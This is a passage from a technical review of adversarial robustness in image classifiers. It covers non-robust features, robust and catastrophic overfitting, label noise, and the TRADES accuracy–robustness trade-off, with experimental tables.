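| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network, starting from noise | 45.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
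| Rebuilt from the robust network, starting from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |

A new network trained on the images rebuilt from the robust network gained considerable robustness without any adversarial training. Its standard test error was 14.6%, compared with 4.7% for ordinary training on the original images, but its measured adversarial error at a budget of 0.25 was 51.8%, compared with 95.5%. The images rebuilt from the ordinary network mostly look like the random image in step 3, so people would call them mislabelled. A network trained on them still had a standard test error of only 12.3%, but it had almost no robustness.

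Both experiments suggest why lower test error can leave adversarial risk high. Ordinary training favors features that help predict the label, even if an opponent could reverse them. A network that uses a fragile pattern to correct some of its remaining errors will have a lower test error, but it also gives the opponent another pattern to manipulate. Adversarial training removes the benefit of using such patterns, as it did for the weak features in the earlier construction.

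This doesn't prove that the two measures must conflict on photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also give a two-dimensional example in which one boundary is both perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training produces another that is accurate but not robust.

### Leakage and copying

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the work, with replies, in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the random-label set may also teach robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is uncorrelated with the label before the attack. Afterwards, it averages +0.1 on images labelled "cat" and −0.1 on images labelled "dog", which is enough to learn from. In the next-class set, with these two classes, an image labelled "cat" is a dog image whose feature value has been shifted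 from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still indicates "dog".

Goh measured the leak with a linear model restricted to ten robust features. The model classified 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when trained on the random-label set, and 6.8%, which is below chance, when trained on the next-class set. The 23.5% is a minimum, since more complex robust features could leak more. Robust features may therefore explain a good part of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-label set, but there is no sign that they explain the 43.7% from the next-class set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept the point in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) and say that they built the next-class set partly to rule out this explanation.

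In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh points out that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers one made by adding a robust, useful pattern to a fragile, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that an attack on such a feature would reverse only the useless part. A network trained on the next-class set would then associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images, but this did not happen.

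Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was copying the old one through the altered images and their labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the method also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be copying weights. They agreed that it copies features, but argued that if those features didn't work on new images, the new network wouldn't either.

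This reply is convincing evidence that the patterns are useful, but it leaves open whether a network would find them in ordinary photographs without the first network's help. Attacks that transfer from one network to another are evidence that it would. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class set. The designs that learned most from it were also, after ordinary training, most often misled by attacks computed against the original network.

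### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. The attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others, trained from different random starts, on the correct class. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these images and with images from ordinary PGD, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels.

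| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The special attack fooled its target almost every time but hardly ever fooled another network. A network trained on its images learned only the visible shapes, with the wrong labels. Even with PGD, the new network followed the shapes more often than the hidden changes, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. With a large ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the network followed the hidden changes more often, at 33.2% to 27.3%. A network can therefore rely more on hidden patterns than on visible ones, but whether it does depends on the set-up.

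Nakkiran also gave an example with no fragile features in the data. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

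Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claim that repairing flaws such as overfitting will not be enough while useful fragile features remain. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this claim, but they also mean that a data set free of fragile features would not guarantee low adversarial risk.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often PGD exploits fragile features and how often it exploits flaws peculiar to one network. For each CIFAR-10 network they attacked, they trained four more with the same recipe and measured how much an attack on the first changed the average output of the other four. A change under a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes suggests a flaw peculiar to the attacked network. At a budget of 1 level, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary network fell below that threshold.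 The share dropped to 40% at 3 levels and 0.2% at 8.

These shares describe only the adversarial perturbations that PGD finds. With a budget of 8 levels, Nakkiran's attack found a private flaw for nearly every image. PGD seems to favour useful features once the budget is large enough to reverse them.

To repair the network's private flaws, Crawford and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights shift slightly. Accuracy under a 1-level attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, but at 8 levels it was still below 1%. The average change needed to reverse the network's useful features stayed at about 3 levels, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network.

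### What the features are good for

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether the fragile patterns should be called useful. They trained networks on both kinds of rebuilt training set, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn from images without labels. The first of these three matches different versions of the same image, the second fills in hidden patches, and the third removes noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with natural images.

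On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well only in training with labels. Attacks transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

That result weakens the idea that fragile patterns carry general information about the content of an image. It matters less for the relation between test error and adversarial risk, since most classifiers learn from labels and the patterns lower their test error. The patterns in this test also came from networks trained with labels, which gave learning from labels an advantage.

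Li and colleagues also found that a network trained on images rebuilt from a robust network kept only 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 12.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels. Crawford and colleagues found 42.2% accuracy under PGD at 3 levels but only 2.0% at 8, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Choosing training images carefully is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training.

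Crawford and colleagues attribute the difference to fragile features that reappear. When they rebuilt the images a second time, using the network trained on the "robust" set, the new images looked like those from an ordinary network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a possible reason, suggesting that many fragile features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers. A training image that preserves the cat also includes its whiskers, and ordinary training can rely on them.

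### Overlapping features inside the network

Some recent work examines whether the way networks store features makes them vulnerable to attack. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 units. More overlap generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They also use superposition to explain the mislabelled-image experiment. They argue that the attack activates useful parts of the network in unusual combinations, and that a new network can learn from those.

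In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted attacks on small networks from the overlaps between the networks' features. PGD attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Attacks can therefore transfer because networks store features in similar ways, as well as because of similar patterns in the data.

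Stevinson and colleagues present this as an addition to the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since overlap is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only cause. The evidence is weaker for large image classifiers. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the overlap in a real network, so they could only show that robust networks appear to have less of it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two accounts in the hypothesis that adversarial training removes fragile features, both because attacks reverse them and because they interfere heavily with other features, and that this reduces overlap.

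### Fragile features without an opponent

Even if fragile features lower test error overall, they may still cause mistakes on some unaltered images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images (10.0%), and only the adversarially trained one was right on 2,140 (4.3%). The 5.7-percentage-point difference is the ordinary network's advantage in standard accuracy.

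The researchers attribute the 2,140 errors to fragile patterns that point to the wrong class. When they removed fine detail from these images, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. Moving the fine detail onto other images produced the same wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases, so the patterns seem to depend on the surrounding image.

The count of 2,140 is probably too high. Any two networks disagree on some images, and a set chosen because one network failed will include many images close to that network's decision boundary, where almost any change corrects a few answers. Cropping 2% of the edge and resizing the image removed 738 images from the set and added 873. Zhang and colleagues interpret this turnover as a sign that the weakness lies in the match between network and data, not in particular bad images. The same turnover would be expected if many of the images were borderline.

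Mouton and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy on medical images with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar defects. On PathMNIST, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 24.9%, while the adversarially trained network's fell from 76.1% to 45.8%. On four of the five datasets, the adversarially trained network did best on the degraded images, although it had the higher test error on clean ones. A hospital whose scanners differ from those used for the training images could therefore have reason to prefer it even if nobody attacks the system. However, Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial defects and did not train the ordinary networks to cope with them. Such training might have reduced the difference.

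## Longer training: test error falls while adversarial risk rises

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that standard test error and adversarial risk can move in opposite directions within a single adversarial training run. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels. Its test error under PGD reached a low of 43.2% shortly after epoch 100. By the end of training, that error had risen to 51.4%, while standard test error had fallen from 13.9% to 13.4%.

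Boundary error, which is adversarial error minus standard error, rose from 29.3% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) to 38.0% at the end of training. The later epochs corrected a net 0.5% of the test images, but they also added 8.7 percentage points to the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the opponent could overturn.

Meanwhile, error under attack on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this combination robust overfitting. Similar overfitting is rare in ordinary training, where test error usually keeps falling or levels off long after a network fits all its training images.

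### Results on four datasets

The table gives errors at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The ℓ∞ budget is 8 levels, except for ImageNet, where it is 4.

| Images | Standard error | Measured adversarial error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10.2% → 10.0% | 39.0% → 45.6% | 28.8% → 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.9% → 13.4% | 43.2% → 51.4% | 29.3% → 38.0% |
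| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% → 45.9% | 71.9% → 78.6% | 24.6% → 32.7% |
| ImageNet | 37.0% → 50.5% | 62.7% → 85.5% | 25.7% → 35.0% |

ImageNet is the exception, since both errors rose. The 13.5-point rise in standard error accounts for more than half of the 22.8-point rise in adversarial error. These figures are rougher than the others because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that other researchers had released, and its errors fluctuated widely between epochs.

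They report 12 such comparisons, including those with ℓ2 budgets and two other training methods. Adversarial error rose in all 12, and standard error fell in 8. Most of the falls were small, and the 0.2-point fall on SVHN is hardly more than the usual variation between epochs. The safer conclusion is that standard error barely changes on the smaller datasets while adversarial error rises by 7 or 8 points.

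The final figures average the last five epochs, but each best figure comes from the single checkpoint that did best on the test images, so luck makes the best figure slightly too low and the rise slightly too large. All the figures come from PGD, so part of the rise could in principle reflect mistakes that PGD missed at the best checkpoint and found later.

### The drop in the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues started with a rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Adversarial test error fell sharply just after the first cut and then began to climb. Schedules that lowered the rate gradually gave smoother curves but did not prevent the climb, and their best checkpoints were worse.

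Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, directly tested the effect of cutting the learning rate. Without a cut, robust accuracy on test images stayed level until the end of training. Whenever they made the cut, robust accuracy then declined. On SVHN, however, Rice and colleagues saw the decline begin before any cut, in a run that started at a learning rate of 0.01. The low learning rate therefore seems to matter more than the cut itself.

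Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to what a network can memorise at a low learning rate. For example, PGD might add fragile cat patterns to a training image of a dog, so that the network classifies it as a cat.

1. At a high learning rate, the network can't fit most of these images one by one. Of the altered images that fooled it at epoch 60, it still got fewer than 25% right after epoch 150.
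2. After the cut, it fits most of them. To do so, it learns to answer "dog" to some cat patterns.
3. On a test image of a cat, an opponent can now get the answer "dog" by strengthening patterns that belong to cats anyway. Such changes are easier to find than patterns from another class.

This account predicts that if training images of dogs were often classified as cats before the cut, test images of cats should be classified as dogs more often after it. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes, and it grew as training continued. There was almost no correlation without the cut, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because similar classes are confused in both directions.

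A larger cut made the decline worse. Increasing the perturbation budget also made it worse up to about 10 levels, but the decline was milder at budgets above that. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports less robust overfitting at 2 levels than at larger budgets up to 8.

### Larger networks and other remedies

Rice and colleagues found that larger networks have lower adversarial error, even though they can fit the training images more closely. A closer fit is therefore not always harmful. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered adversarial error from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best checkpoint and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the end of training. The wider network lowered the whole curve, but its error still rose by 7.0 points after the best checkpoint, compared with 8.2 for the original network.

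They also tried standard remedies for overfitting on ResNet-18, a smaller network. ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation penalise large weights, cutout blanks out a random square of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. For early stopping, "end" means the checkpoint where they stopped.

| Remedy | Adversarial error, best | Adversarial error, end | Standard error, best | Standard error, end |
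|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 46.4% | 55.2% | 14.9% | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 19.0% | 23.3% |

(An appendix gives 51.4% instead of 55.2% for ℓ2 regularisation, but the difference printed beside it is consistent with 55.2%.) None of the other remedies matched early stopping by the end of training. Combining them with early stopping hardly lowered adversarial error further, except for additional unlabelled images, which made a clear difference.

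That conclusion concerns only adversarial error. At its best checkpoint, the network with ℓ2 regularisation had about the same adversarial error as the one with plain early stopping, but its standard error was 3.3 points lower. If repeated runs confirm the result, a developer who cares about both measures would prefer the regularised network.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Early stopping needs a set of images separate from the training and test images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the checkpoint with the lowest PGD error on them. Its adversarial error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint they would have picked using the test set. The margin of error on 1,000 images is about ±3 points, but much of it cancels out when comparing checkpoints on the same images.

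Choosing a checkpoint by standard accuracy, as is usual in ordinary training, would be a mistake here. On the large CIFAR-10 network, developers would choose the final model over the best checkpoint, gaining 0.5 points in standard accuracy but increasing adversarial error by 8.2 points.

The stopping point can also distort comparisons between training methods. In its original paper, TRADES, a method related to adversarial training, had an adversarial error of 43.4%, which seemed a large improvement on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. With the same network design and attack, PGD training reached 42.3% when stopped at its best checkpoint, so most of the apparent improvement had come from stopping early.

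### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training is slow because each training step requires a full PGD attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, replaced PGD with a single gradient step, which cut the training time on CIFAR-10 from 69 minutes to 12. In some versions, robustness to PGD fell to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images, which they named catastrophic overfitting. The table shows test errors at a budget of 8 levels, using a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

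| Attack used in training | Standard error | Measured adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels from the original image | 14.8% | 100% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 28.9% | 61.1% |
| One step of 10 levels from a random start | 16.2% | 53.9% |
| One step of 16 levels from a random start | 14.0% | 100% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 29.1% | 59.6% |
| PGD with seven steps | 17.5% | 49.3% |

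The two networks with the lowest standard error are the two that PGD fools on every image. Choosing among these six networks by standard accuracy would therefore give an adversarial error of 100%.

Part of the fall in standard error after the stopping point comes from further training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, separates this part from the rest by saving a network every 100 batches. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, standard error fell from 27% to 20% while error under ten-step PGD rose from 56% to 89%. Boundary error therefore rose from 29% to 69% in less than one epoch.

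The collapse is a case of gradient masking. Pan found that the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero over the same 100 batches. The one-step attack no longer found harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on unaltered images, which explains why its standard accuracy improved. A developer sees none of the usual warning signs, because the network still resists the attack used in training. Even a three-step PGD attack was too weak to reveal the failure, and accuracy under it rose to 86%.

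Wong and colleagues suggest that the network learns to resist only the changes made by the one-step attack, which move nearly every pixel value by the full 8 levels. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, many of the harmful changes moved pixel values by less than that. A random start makes the one-step changes more varied, and it prevented the collapse in their short runs.

Later work casts doubt on both the explanation and the fix. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that training with a random start still collapses at larger budgets. It attributes the benefit of a random start to smaller changes instead, because the one-step attack treats the loss as a straight line, which is more accurate over a shorter distance. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from epoch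 20 to epoch 70. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network learned to respond to regardless of the rest of the image.

Catastrophic and robust overfitting require different checks. Testing a few training images with a stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting, and Wong and colleagues found that five PGD steps on one batch at the end of each epoch were enough in their runs. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, but only on images outside the training set. It can occur in one-step training even without catastrophic overfitting. In one such run by Rice and colleagues, adversarial error rose from 53.7% to 59.8% while standard error fell from 13.6% to 12.4%.

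*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies for catastrophic overfitting by what they change, such as the random noise or the size of the attack step. Pan changes the network's weights instead. A running average of the weights stayed robust through the collapse, so Pan's method returns the network to this average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. In four CIFAR-10 runs with this step, none collapsed and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5%, whereas two of four runs without it collapsed. Because there were only four runs, Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse with the method could still be as high as 53%. The method also relies on PGD to detect collapse, but one network without the safeguard kept a high validation accuracy under PGD even though it had lost its robustness on the test set.

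### Fitting wrong labels

Ordinary training can also lower robustness without raising test error much, if some of the training labels are wrong. A large network can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still classify new images well. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, show that it can still raise adversarial risk.

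Suppose the inputs form clusters of radius ρ, each with a single correct class.

1. Somebody mislabels a small random share of the training examples.
2. With enough examples, every cluster contains at least one wrong label.
3. A classifier that fits all the labels gives the wrong answer at that example.
4. Every input in the cluster is within 2ρ of it, so an opponent with a budget of 2ρ can move any input there.

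With 100 equally common clusters, 1% wrong labels and 100,000 training examples, there is a more than 99% chance that every cluster contains a wrong label. Adversarial risk is then 100% at a budget of 2ρ. Standard error can still be zero, because the classifier might be wrong only at the exact positions of the mislabelled examples.

To test this, Sanyal and colleagues took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to them. They mislabelled some of the images and trained a network on all of them. When the noise was strong enough for the network to distinguish individual images, it fitted all the labels. Over a range of mislabelling rates, its test error stayed close to zero while its error under PGD rose sharply. With very little noise, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low. In the network's internal representation,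 most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images, as the argument predicts. Nakkiran's black and white images with 10% wrong labels, described earlier, show the same effect.

Adversarial training prevents some of this memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 9,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images (15%). An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one missed 997, 994 of them random. The adversarially trained network still learned about 8,000 of the random labels.

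The same resistance can raise standard error, because a rare but correctly labelled image, such as a cat that resembles no other training image, is hard to distinguish from a mislabelled one. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the ordinary network classified both correctly and the adversarially trained network misclassified both.

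### How far the theory reaches

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove a more extreme result for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. They measure both risks as average squared errors relative to the true function. If θ̂ is the fitted list of weights and α the ℓ2 budget, the opponent can shift a prediction by up to α times the length of θ̂, and

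adversarial risk ≥ standard risk + α² · E‖θ̂‖²

where E is an average over possible true weights and training labels. Under their conditions, the standard risk goes to zero as the training set grows, but the adversarial risk goes to infinity. The true function is robust throughout. The fitted one fails because it has to match random errors in the training labels, which it does with large weights in many directions where ordinary inputs hardly vary. An opponent can exploit them just as in the example of unused weights by Suggala and colleagues. Without errors in the labels, the fitted weights are a projection of the true ones and therefore no longer than them.

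A penalty on large weights shortens θ̂ but makes the predictions less accurate. Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, no penalty strength makes both risks small. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a more favourable earlier result by Chen and colleagues, in which adversarially trained linear classifiers fit their training data and come close to the best possible values of both risks, provided the budget is moderate. Hao and Zhang add that this result requires few label errors.

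In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) drop the assumption of single-class clusters and prove that, with enough randomly mislabelled data, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least 25%. The amount of data needed depends on how many small balls it takes to cover all possible inputs. For MNIST at a budget of 0.2, they estimate at least 10⁷⁸⁴ training images, yet experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also prove that the requirement can't be much lower for classifiers in general. The harm seen in practice must therefore depend on how neural networks fit a wrong label, perhaps by giving the wrong answer in a wide region around the mislabelled point instead of only at that point.

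Real labelling mistakes also seem to do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on human-annotated CIFAR-10 labels, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, and more robust than those trained with 9% random errors. People tend to mislabel unusual images, and few other images lie close enough to these for an opponent to exploit the mistake. So although wrong labels are a proven cause of high adversarial risk, they are probably a minor one on carefully labelled image sets.

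### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

Researchers have recently looked for the cause of robust overfitting in correctly labelled images too. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six robust training methods and ten random starts. They took each network at its best checkpoint and counted the training images that all 60 networks of a design got wrong. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest design. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so wrong labels can't be the main reason that smaller ones fail.

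Lee and Chung prove in a simplified two-layer model how such images could cause robust overfitting. The network can't represent the robust feature that identifies them, so their loss stays high and training keeps adjusting the weights to reduce it. The network can then lower the loss only by memorising random details of each image. Eventually these details outweigh the robust features the network had already learned.

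The number of such images doesn't by itself determine the size of the effect. Rice and colleagues measured the 8.2-point rise on a design that had only 1,697 of them, or 3.4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. A larger network has fewer images that it can't learn robustly, but it also has more capacity to memorise them.

This account suggests a remedy based on adversarial distillation, which trains a "student" network on the class probabilities from a robust "teacher" network instead of on fixed labels. Training does little to make the student memorise the difficult images if the teacher's predictions on them are uncertain, but the student overfits as before if those predictions are confident. A more robust teacher can therefore produce a less robust student, and Lee and Chung recommend choosing a teacher by its uncertainty on these images.

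Papers offer competing explanations for the rise in adversarial risk. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes that late training discards features shared by several classes, such as the wheels that cars and trucks have in common. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists other explanations, based on the stability of training and the complexity of the function a robust network has to represent. These explanations may be compatible, since a network could lose shared features as it memorises individual images.

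Remedies for robust overfitting are better established than explanations of it. Wang and colleagues used a smaller learning-rate cut and a stronger attack after it, among other changes, and saw almost no robust overfitting in 500 epochs. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) lists other approaches, including giving some training images more weight, perturbing the network's parameters during training, and averaging those parameters.

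Averaging the weights over training steps is a simple way to improve robustness. In the benchmark results that Pan reports, it raises the accuracy of ordinary PGD training under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100. The checkpoint in every run was already chosen by validation accuracy under PGD, so this gain is in addition to any from early stopping.

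## Training objectives that set the balance between the two measures

Developers can choose how much standard accuracy to give up for robustness by changing the training objective. Zhang and colleagues split adversarial risk into standard error and boundary error, and designed the TRADES objective around that split. It has one term for each type of error and a weight that sets the balance between them.

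### The TRADES objective

If f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for an image x, the objective is

minimise over θ: E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the unaltered image x. The second penalizes the difference between the network's predictions at x and at the nearby x′ where they differ most. The weight β appears as 1/λ in the original paper.

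Training can't minimise the two errors directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. TRADES replaces each error with a smooth upper bound. With two classes, the classifier can output a single score f(x) whose sign gives the answer. If an adversary can flip the answer, the product f(x)·f(x′) is zero or negative for some allowed perturbed input x′. Zhang and colleagues use a loss φ that is at least 1 in that case, such as φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). The average loss is then at least the share of inputs whose answer can flip, which includes all of the boundary error.

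The penalty also counts drops in the score that don't change the answer. A drop from 1 to 0.5, for example, gives a penalty of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues checked the bound on a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 3s, and called the gap between the bound and the measured adversarial error very small. The gap was about 0.6 percentage points, but the error was also only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the error. Their proof covers two classes, and they describe the version for more classes as a heuristic.

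The penalty does not use the correct label, and on its own it favours a network that gives every image the same answer. On the striped line, a very large β leads to that constant classifier, and a very small β leads to the perfectly accurate one.

One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 images and compute the network's predictions.
2. Add very slight random noise to a copy of each image. Without the noise, the two predictions would be identical and the gradient would be zero.
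3. Change each copy in ten steps of about 2 levels, always in the direction that moves its prediction further from the original one, and keep the total change within 8 levels.
4. Compute the label loss on the original images and add β times the difference between the two predictions.
5. Adjust the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this sum.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the altered copy. The label loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and the penalty is −0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.4, or 0.55. With β = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.06 to the sum, about half the label loss. With β = 5, it adds 2.76, 26 times the label loss.

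### The price of a point of robust accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β and attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8 levels. The last column gives the points of standard accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained, relative to the row above.

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
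| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 1.59 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 3.03 |

Over the whole range, standard accuracy falls by 9.6 points and robust accuracy rises by 24.1, an average loss of 0.40 points of standard accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. The first doubling of β brings nearly half of the robust gain, and the ratio of loss to gain rises steeply after β = 2. The ratios for individual steps are rough, because many of the accuracies have a margin of 0.2 to 0.4 points. The last step's ratio is especially uncertain, because robust accuracy rose by only 0.39 points. From β = 3 to β = 5, the ratio averages 2.2.

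The decomposition helps explain the rise. Between β = 4 and β = 5, boundary error fell by 1.57 points but standard error rose by 1.18, so adversarial risk, which is their sum, fell by only 0.39 points.

The best β depends on how often attacks occur. If an opponent attacks a share q of the inputs, the overall error rate is (1 − q)·R_std + q·R_adv. Raising β lowers this rate only if the increase in R_std divided by the decrease in R_adv is below q/(1 − q). Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 is worthwhile if the opponent attacks at least 14% of inputs. The threshold is 34% for raising β from 1 to 2 and 75% for raising it from 4 to 5.

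The trade-off also depends on the task. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and reduced standard accuracy by only 0.25 points. On CIFAR-10, with a much larger network, raising β from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy by 7.5 points and reduced standard accuracy by 3.7 points, a loss of about half a point for each point gained.

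At β = 1, that larger network beat the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues on both measures, with 88.6% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy against 87.3% and 47.0%. However, Rice and colleagues found that much of the published advantage of TRADES came from early stopping. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared TRADES with adversarial training under AutoAttack, using each method's best checkpoint. With a ResNet-18, TRADES had 0.9 points more robust accuracy but 3.3 points less standard accuracy.

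### The size of the training perturbation

The training budget ε is a second setting, which determines how far from each image training searches for changes in the prediction, changes that the loss then weights by β.

Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget can leave standard accuracy almost unchanged. The table gives results from *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* for four network designs on ImageNet100, with ordinary training and with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Robust accuracy is measured at the same budget.

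| Network | Standard, ordinary training | Standard, trained at 0.25 | Robust, ordinary training | Robust, trained at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.00% | 79.28% | 45.92% | 73.60% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.50% | 80.22% | 51.44% | 74.88% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.30% | 83.24% | 57.48% | 78.32% |
| VGG-16-BN | 82.52% | 80.02% | 41.36% | 74.56% |

After adversarial training, ResNet-50 gained 27.7 points of robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy rose by 0.28 points, but that is only 14 of 5,000 test images, too few to show that adversarial training improved it. VGG-16-BN gained 33.2 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.5 points of standard accuracy, or about 0.08 points lost for each point gained. Across all four designs, boundary error fell from 26–41% under ordinary training to 4.9–5.7% after adversarial training, and the more accurate networks were then also more robust.

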